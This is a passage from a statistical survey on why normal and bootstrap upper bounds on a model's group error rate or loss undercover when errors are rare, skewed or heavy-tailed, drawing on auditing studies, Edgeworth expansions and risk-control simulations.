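A bootstrap resample contains only losses that occur in the sample, so its mean can never exceed the largest observed loss. If the model makes errors on a group so rarely that none appear in the sample, none appear in any resample either. Because the bootstrap uses the sample in place of the population, it then computes the bound as if the model never made errors on that group.

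The normal and percentile bounds also collapse for graded losses when most of the losses are zero. Suppose a grader scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 1, giving 98% of answers a 0 and the rest an average of 0.5, so the group risk is 1%. In a group of 50, all the scores are 0 in 36% of samples, and both bounds are then 0. Coverage is therefore at most 64%, the same ceiling as for a 0-1 loss with a 2% error rate, because the ceiling depends on how often the loss is above zero. The same problem occurs when the typical loss is a constant above zero. If the grader gives every unremarkable answer 0.05 instead of 0, a sample without a bad answer has S = 0, and both bounds are 0.05, below the true risk.

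### The evidence from simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested this in their main experiment with independent questions, which used 80,000 simulated evaluations at four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated it with five random seeds, and the standard error of the coverage estimates was about a tenth of a percentage point or less. In small samples, coverage was well below nominal for the normal and bootstrap intervals but close to nominal for Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals from a Beta-Bernoulli model. At 100 questions, the two-sided 95% normal interval had 92.5% coverage.

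The 92.5% averages over accuracies from 0 to 1, and only about five of the 100 simulated models would have had an error rate below 5%. Adding up binomial probabilities gives the coverage at each rate:

| True error rate | Coverage of the two-sided 95% normal interval, 100 questions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 87.7% |
| 2% | 86.6% |
| 1% | 63.3% |

The average is thus close for a model that is wrong 10% or 20% of the time, but far too high for one that is wrong 5% of the time or less. Bowyer and colleagues report much the same behaviour with other distributions of accuracy and with accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The lowest fixed error rate was 5%, so these runs leave out the lower rates, where the collapse is worst.

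The Wilson interval avoids the collapse because it doesn't estimate the spread from the sample. For each candidate rate R, it uses the spread that the observed rate would have if R were true, which is sqrt(R(1 − R)/n), and it keeps R if M lies within z such spreads of it. With no errors, M is 0, and the largest R it keeps satisfies

R = z × sqrt(R(1 − R) / n), so R = z² / (n + z²).

With no errors in 100 examples, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 2.6%. This is slightly below the smallest valid bound, about 3/n, so the Wilson bound can also undercover. When the true rate is just above 2.6%, its coverage is 93%, which falls short of 95% by far less than the normal bound's coverage does.

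The Beta-Bernoulli model starts from a uniform prior over the accuracy, which has the same effect as adding one correct and one wrong answer to the data. After 100 correct answers, its 95% upper limit on the error rate is 2.9%. Its good result in the main experiment was guaranteed, because a 95% Bayesian interval covers exactly 95% of the time on average when the true values come from the same distribution as the prior. In reruns with other distributions, which are a better test, Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer for an upper bound than being too narrow. The problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

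### Advice from education research

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size*, study how researchers measure group bias in models that predict outcomes such as student dropout. They simulated a classifier that was equally accurate for everyone and compared a small group's false positive rate with everyone else's. With 10 students in the group, 990 others and a 10% error rate, the difference ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points across the middle 90% of runs, though the true difference was zero. They conclude that a single reported difference is not evidence of bias and that researchers should report an interval.

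Choi and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't collect more data resample the few cases they have, but this is a bad idea for error rates. In their own simulation, 30% of students are true positives, so a group of 10 has seven students who could produce a false positive. Each has a 10% chance of doing so, and the chance that none does is 0.9^7, or 48%. In almost half of all samples, the bootstrap would therefore put the small group's false positive rate at 0 with no uncertainty. If the other students' observed rate were 10%, a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference would run from about −12 to −8 percentage points. A researcher would conclude that the classifier favours the small group, when it treats both groups alike.

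Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues give more careful advice. For differences between proportions, such as false positive rates, they recommend Newcombe's hybrid score method, which combines a Wilson interval from each group. For the same data, it gives an interval of roughly −12 to +26 points. This interval includes zero, and it is wide because seven students provide little information. They reserve the BCa bootstrap for measures that aren't proportions, such as the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

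The bootstrap is a reasonable choice for the AUC in a large group because no simple binomial formula applies. In a small group, the bootstrap interval for the AUC can also shrink to a single point. If every positive case in the sample ranks above every negative one, the AUC is 1 in the sample and in every resample where it can be computed. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals systematically undercovered for the F1 score, which also isn't a simple average. Choi and colleagues didn't measure coverage, and their real-data example used large groups of 2,381 women and 1,249 men.

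### What auditors found

Financial auditors ran into this problem decades before machine-learning evaluators did. An auditor checks a sample of a company's recorded amounts to find an upper bound on the total error in the books, but most items are correct, so most of the errors are zero. A National Research Council panel reported in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* that the median share of items with an error was 2.4% across 55 sets of accounts receivable. Even though an accounting firm had chosen these accounts because they contained many errors, a sample of 100 items from the median account would typically contain only two or three with errors.

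The best-known test is Neter and Loebbecke's *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (1975). They started from four real sets of accounts, created versions with different error rates, and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each version. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, reproduces their coverage figures for nominal 95.4% two-sided normal intervals. The results below are for the two sets in which every error overstated the true amount, with the total estimated from the average error per item. They are shown alongside the ceiling for samples of 100.

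| Share of items with an error | Medium-size manufacturer | Large manufacturer | Ceiling from error-free samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23.3% | 21.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 36.8% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 73.7% | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 62.0% | above 99.9% |
| 30% | 90.8% | 74.8% | above 99.9% |

Coverage is far below the ceiling in every row, so error-free samples explain only part of the failure. The rest comes from the skewed sizes of the errors. A sample with one small error gives a small positive bound, which can still be well below the true total. Swinamer quotes the auditing researchers Anderson and Teitlebaum, who warn that treating two or three small errors as typical assumes "exactly what the auditor should be setting out to prove", namely that there are no large ones. According to the panel's summary of the study, whenever the interval missed the true total error at error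 rates up to 10%, it was entirely below it.

The panel also reproduces a simulation by Frost and Tamura from 1987, which separates the two causes more cleanly. They drew the sizes of the errors from an exponential distribution and counted how often the true total exceeded the upper end of a two-sided 95% normal interval, which should happen 2.5% of the time. With errors in 1% of items, the results were:

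| Items sampled | Expected errors | True total above the upper end | Chance of an error-free sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| 200 | 2 | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| 400 | 4 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 800 | 8 | 14.4% | under 0.1% |

Samples with no errors account for nearly all the misses when the expected number of errors is 0.5, and for almost none when it is eight. For a given expected number of errors, the miss rate barely depends on the sample size. With 50 items and a 16% error rate, which also gives eight expected errors, the miss rate was 14.0%. A published bound for a group of 800 with eight errors is therefore about as reliable as one for a group of 50 with eight.

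Auditors could get a nonzero standard error from a sample with no errors by estimating an account's correct total directly and subtracting it from the recorded total, but the result was less precise. In one of Neter and Loebbecke's accounts, where 0.5% of items had errors, the standard error was 24% of the account's value with this method and 0.1% when they used the errors themselves.

Bootstrap intervals also undercovered in auditing. Swinamer describes a study by Biddle, Bruton and Siegel, who drew 2,000 samples from each of 24 combinations of account, error rate and sample size. For accounts with only overstatements, the percentile interval did better than the normal interval and the basic interval did worse than both, as expected given the skewness of error rates. Even the percentile interval often had coverage well below nominal.

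Another researcher, Clayton, tried to fix the bootstrap-t for audits. Clayton dropped resamples that contained no errors, and if a resample's standard error was less than a tenth of the original sample's, replaced it with the original sample's. If the original sample had no errors, Clayton used the exact binomial bound instead of resampling.

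## Losses that are mostly small with a few large ones

An upper bound can fail even when the sample contains many errors, as it did in Neter and Loebbecke's audits when 30% of items had errors. When most losses are small and a few are large, the sample mean and the estimated spread both depend heavily on how many of the large losses the sample includes.

### Why a low mean comes with a short margin

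Suppose a grader scores the harm in a chatbot's answers to one group of users. Harmless answers make up 90% and score 0, another 8% have a minor fault and score 0.1, and the remaining 2% are seriously harmful and score 1. The group risk is 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1, or 2.8%. A calibration set of 50 answers typically contains four minor faults and one seriously harmful answer, but the number of seriously harmful ones varies. This is what the normal bound looks like with four minor faults:

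| Seriously harmful answers in the sample | Probability | Mean loss | Standard error | 95% normal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 37.2% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 9.4% |

More than a third of samples contain no seriously harmful answer. Almost all of these still contain minor faults, so the standard error is above zero and the bound looks normal. But the mean is too low, the standard error is about a fifth of its usual size, and the bound is typically half the true risk of 2.8%. The bound exceeds the true risk only if at least ten of the 50 answers have minor faults, which is rare, so coverage is only about 64%.

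The link between the mean and the spread follows from a standard result. The covariance of M and S² is the third central moment of the loss divided by n, where n is the number of examples from the group. The variances of M and S² also shrink in proportion to 1/n, so n cancels and the correlation tends to a constant:

correlation of M and S² ≈ skewness / sqrt(kurtosis − 1)

Skewness is the average cubed difference between a loss and the group risk, divided by sigma³, and kurtosis is the average fourth power of that difference, divided by sigma⁴. The correlation between M and S² is 0 for symmetric losses, 0.71 for exponentially distributed losses and 0.98 for the harm scores. For a 0-1 loss it is essentially 1, because M determines S². Hesterberg also notes that the mean and standard deviation are positively correlated when the data are positively skewed, and that collecting more data doesn't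 reduce the correlation.

A good bound therefore has to extend much further above a low mean than the normal formula does. In an example from Hesterberg where the sampling distribution of the mean has a skewness of 2/3, a correct 95% upper bound lies 2.75 standard errors above the sample mean. The normal bound lies 1.64 standard errors above it and falls below the true mean about 13% of the time. The percentile bound, at 1.81 standard errors, does so about 12% of the time.

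Hesterberg says that this runs against most people's intuition. People who see a few very large losses tend to suspect that the sample mean is too high and want to discount those losses. But large losses are evidence of a long tail, which another sample could miss. If a sample contains more large losses than usual, its mean is too high, but so is its standard error, so the upper bound is loose rather than too low.

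### How far coverage falls

Statisticians measure the damage with an Edgeworth expansion, a series of corrections to the normal approximation in powers of 1/sqrt(n). Bertrand and Maumy-Bertrand (2018), in *A Sheet of Maple to Compute Second-Order Edgeworth Expansions and Related Quantities*, give the terms for the ratio T = (M − R_g) / (S / sqrt(n)). The coverage of the normal bound follows in three steps:

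1. If the losses have skewness g, T has a mean of about −g / (2 sqrt(n)) and a skewness of about −2g / sqrt(n). So T is shifted to the left, and its long tail is on the left too.
2. Putting both facts into the expansion gives P(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + g(2x² + 1)φ(x) / (6 sqrt(n)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ is its density.
3. The normal bound fails when T < −z, where z is the normal quantile for the nominal level. Setting x = −z gives the failure probability, and subtracting it from 1 gives the coverage:

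coverage ≈ (1 − alpha) − g × (2z² + 1) × φ(z) / (6 sqrt(n))

At the 95% level z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so coverage falls short by about 0.11 × g / sqrt(n).

For a 0-1 loss with error rate p, the skewness is (1 − 2p) / sqrt(p(1 − p)). With p = 5% and n = 100, the skewness is 0.9 / 0.218, or 4.13. The shortfall is then 0.11 × 4.13 / 10, or 4.6 percentage points, so the predicted coverage is 90.4%. Adding up binomial probabilities gives an exact coverage of 88.2%, because the bound falls below 5% whenever the sample contains two errors or fewer. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the next term in the expansion, which shrinks like 1/n and lowers the prediction by another 1.9 points, to 88.6%.

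| True error rate | Skewness | Predicted coverage, 100 examples | Exact coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 2.67 | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 4.13 | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| 2% | 6.86 | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 9.85 | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The one-term formula is useful for detecting undercoverage, but it overestimates coverage when the sample is likely to contain none of the large losses. For the harm scores, which have a skewness of 6.5, it predicts 85% coverage, but the actual coverage is about 64%.

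At low error rates, g / sqrt(n) is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of errors. The shortfall is about 11 points divided by that square root, or 5.5 points with four expected errors, 2.2 with 25 and 1.1 with 100. This matches the simulated audits, in which the miss rate depended on the expected number of errors and hardly at all on the sample size. By this formula, the normal bound needs about 2,100 examples to reach 94% coverage when the error rate is 5%, and about 11,800 when it is 1%.

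Hesterberg finds that for exponentially distributed data, which has a skewness of 2, a 95% interval based on the normal approximation needs 5,000 observations before the miss rate at each end is within 10% of the intended 2.5%, although textbooks often say that 30 are enough. In another of Hesterberg's examples, from a dispute over how quickly Verizon repaired phone lines, a 95% interval based on 1,664 repair times lay entirely below the true mean 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. Cutting this excess to about a quarter of its size would have taken about 16 times as much data.

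### Why coverage jumps when the loss is 0 or 1

At a fixed sample size, coverage drops suddenly at certain points as the true rate rises, just as it does when the sample grows. Each drop occurs when the true rate rises above the bound computed from some number of errors.

With 100 examples, the normal bound is 4.3% after two errors and 5.8% after three. Coverage falls from 93% to 81% as the true rate passes 4.3%, climbs back to 93% as the rate approaches 5.8%, and then falls to 84%. The 5% rate in the worked example is about midway between these two drops, so discreteness has little effect on its coverage, though it would have a large effect at 4.4% or 5.7%.

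Brown and colleagues report that the two-sided 95% interval with 100 examples has 95.2% coverage at an error rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage drops because the interval's upper end after six errors is 10.65%, between the two rates, and about 4% of samples have exactly six errors. Discreteness can also lower coverage without skewness. At a true rate of 50%, where the skewness is zero, the same interval's coverage is 95.1% with 17 examples and 91.9% with 40.

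Brown and colleagues note that no method can avoid noticeable jumps in coverage unless it adds random noise to the interval. The jumps shrink in proportion to 1/sqrt(n), as the skewness error does. Since the evaluator doesn't know the true rate, good coverage at one combination of p and n is weak evidence that a method is safe.

### Why two-sided intervals can look healthy

The skewness error has opposite signs at the two ends of an interval. The lower end misses when T is above z, and the same expansion gives a probability of

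alpha − g × (2z² + 1) × φ(z) / (6 sqrt(n)),

with alpha now the failure probability at each end. The upper end misses more often than it should by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the total. What remains for a smooth loss shrinks like 1/n.

At a 10.6% error rate, the interval with 95.2% coverage lies entirely below the true rate in 3.9% of samples and entirely above it in 0.8%, instead of 2.5% each way. The total coverage alone would make the interval look fine, although its upper end fails more than one and a half times as often as intended. At a 10.7% error rate, the interval is too low in 8.0% of samples. Hesterberg considers such an interval biased, since people nearly always use the result in one direction.

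*Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (Liu and Kott, 2009) warns for this reason that a good two-sided method may make a poor one-sided bound. The two-sided Wilson interval is an example. Each of its endpoints is biased, even though *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) finds that its coverage fluctuates around the nominal level, which is the best one can expect with count data.

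### Which bounds improve faster

A bound's one-sided error is the difference between its coverage and its nominal level. For the normal, percentile and basic bounds, this error shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), so halving it takes four times as many examples. For the bootstrap-t and BCa bounds, it shrinks like 1/n, so doubling the examples halves it. Hall's 1988 comparison, which favoured those two methods, used this kind of analysis.

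The expansion also explains the ranking among the slower three. To have the right coverage up to terms of order 1/n, a bound must add

z + g(2z² + 1) / (6 sqrt(n))

standard errors to the mean. The percentile bound adds z + g(z² − 1) / (6 sqrt(n)), which moves in the right direction but not far enough. The basic bound subtracts the term that the percentile bound adds. Take a graded loss with a skewness of 2 and 100 examples:

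| Bound | Standard errors added to the mean | Predicted coverage | One-sided error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.59 | 92.2% | 1/sqrt(n) |
| Normal | 1.64 | 92.8% | 1/sqrt(n) |
| Percentile | 1.70 | 93.4% | 1/sqrt(n) |
| Bootstrap-t and BCa | about 1.86 | close to 95% | 1/n |

The differences are modest at this skewness, and in a sample of 100 the terms left out of the table may matter as much. The gap between the two convergence rates matters more in groups of several hundred or more, where the 1/n errors are small but the 1/sqrt(n) errors are not.

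The faster rate also depends on the loss, because the expansions require a distribution with no gaps between possible values, and counts have such gaps. Bertrand and Maumy-Bertrand state this requirement for their expansions. With a 0-1 loss the jumps remain, and they shrink only like 1/sqrt(n) whichever method the evaluator uses.

*Adjusted empirical likelihood with high-order one-sided coverage precision* (2012) presents a procedure for one-sided intervals with a coverage error of order n^(−3/2). It notes that many methods reach an error of order 1/n² for two-sided intervals but only 1/sqrt(n) for one-sided ones.

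### Correcting the bound for skewness

An evaluator can also add the missing term directly, without resampling:

UCB_g = M + [z + ĝ(2z² + 1) / (6 sqrt(n))] × S / sqrt(n)

Here ĝ is the skewness of the observed losses. The lecture notes *Second Order Accurate One-Sided Bounds* derive the matching lower bound and show that its error is of order 1/n. Hesterberg describes a version of the interval that uses the t quantile instead of z.

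For a 0-1 loss the extra term simplifies to (z²/3 + 1/6)(1 − 2M) / n, which Liu and Kott trace to a 1982 paper by Hall. At the 95% level it is about 1.07(1 − 2M) / n, so at low error rates the correction adds roughly one error to the count. With 5 errors in 100 examples, the correction raises the bound from 8.6% to 9.5%, closer to the exact binomial bound of 10.2%.

Cai (2005), in *One-sided confidence intervals in discrete distributions*, showed that both the Wald and the score interval, which is another name for the Wilson interval, have a systematic bias when used one-sided. The bias of the score bound comes from the same expansion. Because the score method doesn't estimate the spread from the sample, the distribution of its statistic has its long tail on the right instead of the left. Its coverage is about

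(1 − alpha) + g × (z² − 1) × φ(z) / (6 sqrt(n)).

For p = 5% and n = 100, the score bound's approximate coverage is 96.2%, and its exact coverage is 96.3%. So when the error rate is low, the score upper bound overcovers, but by much less than the Wald bound undercovers. When the error rate is above 50%, the skewness is negative and the score bound undercovers.

Liu and Kott compared ten one-sided methods on samples of 30, using exact binomial summation. The Wald and Wilson bounds were biased in opposite directions, and Wilson's bias was smaller. Cai's bound and one of their own, which both correct for skewness, had coverage close to nominal almost everywhere. Their Wald results are better than the plain formula would give, because they substituted the exact binomial bound whenever a sample had no errors or only errors.

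The corrections stop helping when the sample contains too few errors to correct. With 100 examples, exact binomial coverage is as follows:

| True error rate | Normal | Skewness-corrected (Hall) | Score (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 5% | 88.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 1.1% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 100% |

After an error-free sample of 100, Hall's corrected bound is 1.07%, Cai's is 2.0%, Liu and Kott's is 2.1%, and the exact bound is 3.0%. If the true rate lies between one of the first three figures and 3.0%, more than 5% of samples are error-free, and that method's bound is too low for all of them. Liu and Kott report that with 30 examples, coverage near this boundary dips to 88% for Cai's bound and 90.1% for theirs.

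Correcting for skewness is difficult with graded losses because the evaluator has to estimate the skewness from the same sample. In the harm-score example, if a sample has four minor faults and no seriously harmful answers, the observed skewness is 3.1, less than half the true 6.5. The correction raises the bound only from 1.4% to 1.6%, and the bootstrap-t gives 2.0%. Both are well below the true risk of 2.8%, because nothing in those 50 scores indicates that a score of 1 is possible. Skewness corrections are suited to samples that contain a fair number of large losses, but not quite the right share.

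### Simulated losses with small means

Bates and colleagues found that the normal bound can undercover when the true mean is small. They drew losses from two families. Bernoulli losses are either 0 or 1, while Beta losses can take any value between 0 and 1, with a parameter a that controls how tightly they cluster around their mean. They gave both families means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and drew samples of five sizes from 100 to 10,000. Their main comparison used 90% bounds.

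For the Bernoulli losses one can reproduce the pattern from binomial probabilities. The coverage of the 90% normal bound is:

| Mean loss | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| 0.01 | 63.4% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 87.0% |

A small mean is harmful here because it makes a 0-1 loss more skewed, with a skewness of 9.8 at a mean of 0.01 and 31.6 at 0.001. For a beta loss with a = 1, reducing the mean from 0.01 to 0.001 only raises the skewness from 1.9 to 2.0. The value of a matters more. At a mean of 0.01, the skewness is 5.4 with a = 0.1, where most losses are close to zero and a few are much larger, and 0.6 with a = 10. For a 90% bound with 100 examples, the one-term formula gives a coverage shortfall of 6.8 points for a = 0.1, 2.4 points for a = 1 and 0.8 points for a = 10. A low average loss is therefore not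 enough to tell an evaluator whether the normal bound is safe. A histogram of the losses is more informative, although it too can miss a rare large value.

Bates and colleagues left the normal bound out of their comparison of how tight the bounds were because it missed its target coverage in most settings.

### When a sparse loss leads to an unsafe threshold

A simulation in an appendix to *PAC Reasoning* (2025) tests how undercoverage affects the choice of a threshold. The paper studies the same kind of system as Huang and colleagues, with a fast and a slow model. Because the data are simulated, the true risk at every threshold is known.

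Each simulated input has an uncertainty score s, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The fast model errs with probability 0.01 + 0.20s², and the tolerance is 4%. In a sparse version of the test, every error probability and the tolerance are a quarter as large, so the tolerance is 1%. The procedure tries 1,000 thresholds in order, starting from the most cautious, and stops at the first whose 95% upper bound exceeds the tolerance. A violation occurs when the true risk at the chosen threshold is above the tolerance. With 1,000 repetitions per setting, the violation rates were:

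| Examples | Tolerance | Expected errors at the tolerance | Normal bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 20 | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The normal bound's 11.7% has a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.9%, so chance doesn't explain the excess over the allowed 5%. The 5.8% in the last row is compatible with 5%.

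The binomial distribution explains these results. The procedure can end on an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one, where the true risk is barely above the tolerance. With 500 examples and a 1% tolerance, the normal bound is below 1% when the sample has at most two errors, which happens about 12% of the time. The exact binomial bound is below 1% only with at most one error, which happens about 4% of the time.

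The simulation uses every example exactly once, whereas the paper's algorithm resamples the calibration data, so these violations come from the normal approximation alone. The expected number of errors again predicts the violation rate better than the sample size does. The expected number of errors is 20 both for the test with 2,000 examples and a 1% tolerance and for the test with 500 examples and a 4% tolerance, and the difference between their violation rates (5.8% and 6.7%) could be due to chance.

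## Heavy-tailed and unbounded losses

Most of the losses discussed so far are at most 1. Evaluators also use losses with no natural limit, such as the dollar cost of a wrong decision, the squared error of a forecast, or a harm score that counts some mistakes far more than others. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a mistake on an MRI scan has a loss of 100 if the patient had a stroke and 0.1 if the scan was normal. As with the harm scores in the previous section, a small sample can miss the rare losses that make up much of the risk, but here those losses can be arbitrarily large.

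How much the bounds undercover depends on how quickly large losses become rare. Statisticians describe this with moments, where the k-th moment of a loss L is the average of L^k. If the chance that a loss exceeds x shrinks like x^(−a), where a is called the tail index, every moment of order a or higher is infinite. A smaller index means a heavier tail.

| Tail index | What is finite | Normal bound in very large samples | Ordinary bootstrap in very large samples |
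|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Mean, variance, skewness | Correct | Correct |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Mean, variance | Correct, but slower to get there | Correct |
| Exactly 2 | Mean | Correct, but very slow to get there | Correct |
| Between 1 and 2 | Mean | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 or less | Nothing | No finite risk to bound | No finite risk to bound |

When the tail index is exactly 2, the variance is infinite, but Cornea and Davidson (2012) point out in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions* that the ratio T still has a normal limit. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that the bootstrap fails for heavier tails.

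### Importance weights

A 0-1 loss can also have a long tail when an evaluator reweights a sample to represent a different population. Each example's importance weight is its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the sampled population. The average of weight times loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk in the target population.

Suppose the hospital has 200 labelled cases of the rare condition from a clinic where 1% of such patients are over 80, and it wants to use the model in a region where 20% are. Each patient over 80 gets a weight of 20, and every other patient gets 0.81. If patients over 80 were rarer in the clinic, their weight would be larger and fewer cases would carry it. If the model errs on 30% of patients over 80 and 2% of the rest, the risk in the region is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%. But only 0.3% of the clinic's cases are errors on patients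 over 80, so 55% of samples contain none. In those samples, the weighted mean is about 1.6% and the 95% normal bound is about 2.9%, which is below the true risk, so coverage is only about 45%.

Weights can become very large when each example is a sequence of decisions. In reinforcement learning, off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how well another would do. The weight of a record is the product, over its steps, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) computed these weights for a simulated driving task with 20 steps and a total reward (return) rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Some action was nearly three times as likely under the new policy, so a record that repeated it 20 times would have a weight above a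 billion. In 100,000 records, the largest weighted return was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

### Finite variance with extreme skewness

Bounded weights have finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies to them, but the normal approximation may still be too poor to use at any sample size the evaluator can obtain.

A log-normal loss whose logarithm has mean −2 and standard deviation 2 has mean 1 and finite moments of every order, but its skewness is 414. Its median is 0.14, and a quarter of its expected value comes from losses above 28, which occur about once in 267 examples. In 69% of samples of 100, no loss is that large.

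The standard deviation is even harder to estimate than the mean. Half of the average squared loss comes from losses above 403, which occur about once in 31,600 examples. Even among samples of 10,000 examples, 73% contain no such loss, and S is then usually well below the true standard deviation of 7.3. By the one-term formula for skewed losses, a 90% normal bound would still have only 89% coverage with 27 million examples, and the terms the formula omits reduce coverage further.

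### Infinite variance

If the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the group risk is finite but the variance is infinite, so S has no finite value to estimate. The sample mean still converges to the risk, but more slowly. For the simplest such tails, the error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/a)) (Romano and Wolf, 1999, *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*). With an index of 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many examples instead of four. In the limit, the rescaled error follows a stable distribution instead of a normal one. T also has a limiting distribution, but its shape depends on the tail index and on how the tail splits between the two sides, so the quantile 1.645 no longer corresponds to 95%.

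The bootstrap also fails when losses have infinite variance. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of the mean then has a random limit as the sample grows, so two evaluators with very large samples from the same group would still get different bootstrap distributions.

The cause is the largest loss in the sample. Suppose that losses exceed x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x above 1, which gives a risk of 3. In samples of 100, the largest loss is typically about 28, but it is below 10.5 in 5% of samples and above 156 in another 5%. A resample omits this loss about 37% of the time, includes it once about 37% of the time, and includes it at least twice otherwise. Each copy adds a hundredth of its value to the resample mean, so this loss alone contributes a standard deviation of about 0.1 if it is 10.5 and 1.6 if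 it is 156. If the variance were finite, the influence of any single loss would fade as the sample grew. With these losses, the 95th percentile of the largest loss remains about 15 times the 5th percentile, however large the sample.

Hall (1990) found the same cause in general in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*. When the bootstrap distribution fails to converge, a few extreme sample values determine how it behaves.

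### Why no finite bound works for every loss

One might hope for a cleverer method that holds for any loss. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that there isn't one. For upper bounds on a loss that is never negative, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a method gives a valid 95% upper bound from 1,000 examples whatever the distribution of the losses, as long as its mean is finite.
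2. Take any group, with loss distribution F, and any number B, however large.
3. Build a second distribution G. With probability 99.999% it draws a loss from F, and otherwise it returns a huge loss H. Make H large enough that the mean of G exceeds B. If B is 1,000, an H of 100 million or more will do.
4. A sample of 1,000 from G contains no H with probability 0.99999^1000, or 99%. Such a sample is indistinguishable from a sample from F.
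5. The method is valid for G, so on samples from G its bound exceeds B at least 95% of the time. On samples from F, it must then exceed B at least 94% of the time.
6. Making H rarer and larger brings the 94% as close to 95% as one likes. Since B was arbitrary, the bound on samples from F must be infinite at least 95% of the time.

Bates and colleagues state the result in this form. The converse is also a problem for normal and bootstrap bounds, because they are always finite when computed from ordinary data. For any such method, one can choose a loss value H so large that the bound fails whenever the sample contains no H. The lowest coverage over all loss distributions is therefore zero. Chen (2023) works through this corollary in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

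Knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help, because G has a finite variance whenever F does, and the same is true of every higher moment. The evaluator needs a number, such as a limit on the loss or on its variance. For losses known to lie between 0 and 1, finite bounds with guaranteed coverage exist. But a high limit makes the bound loose. If the largest possible loss is 100, as with the MRI scans, then after 200 scans without a mistake a valid 95% upper bound on the mean loss can't be below about 1.5. A 1.49% chance of a loss of 100 gives a mean loss of 1.49, and the loss would not appear in about 5% of samples of that size.

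### The simulation with unbounded losses

Bates and colleagues tested the normal bound on three families of unbounded loss, each in a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed version and all rescaled to a mean of 1. They used the same sample sizes and number of repetitions as in their test with bounded losses. The skewness figures below follow from their parameters.

| Loss | Light-tailed version | Skewness | Heavy-tailed version | Skewness |
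|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | shape 1 | 2.0 | shape 0.05 | 8.9 |
| Squared t | 100 degrees of freedom | 3.0 | 4 degrees of freedom | none (infinite variance) |
| Log-normal | log has mean −0.125, s.d. 0.5 | 1.8 | log has mean −2, s.d. 2 | 414 |

At a failure probability of 10%, the normal bound had close to 90% coverage for the light-tailed losses but fell far short of that for the heavy-tailed ones.

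Two of the three heavy-tailed losses, the gamma and the log-normal, have all their moments. For the gamma loss, the one-term formula predicts a shortfall of 11 points with 100 examples but only about 1 point with 10,000. The log-normal loss is far too skewed for 10,000 examples to be enough. The third loss, the squared t with 4 degrees of freedom, is what an evaluator gets by squaring forecast errors with a moderately heavy tail. Its variance is infinite, but because its tail index is exactly 2, the normal bound does eventually have the right coverage, though convergence is extremely slow.

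Bates and colleagues recommend the normal bound when the sample is moderately large and the evaluator believes the losses are light-tailed. That belief is the weak point, because the sample may show no sign of a heavy tail and the evaluator has to rely on knowledge of how the losses arise.

### A bound that assumes a coefficient of variation

For the other cases they recommend a bound based on an inequality by Pinelis and Utev. It requires a limit on the coefficient of variation c, which is the standard deviation of the loss divided by its mean. For non-negative losses and a candidate risk R above the sample mean M, let r = M / R. The chance of a sample mean as low as M is then at most

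exp(−n / (c² + 1) × (1 − r + r × ln r)).

The upper bound is the largest R for which this is at least alpha.

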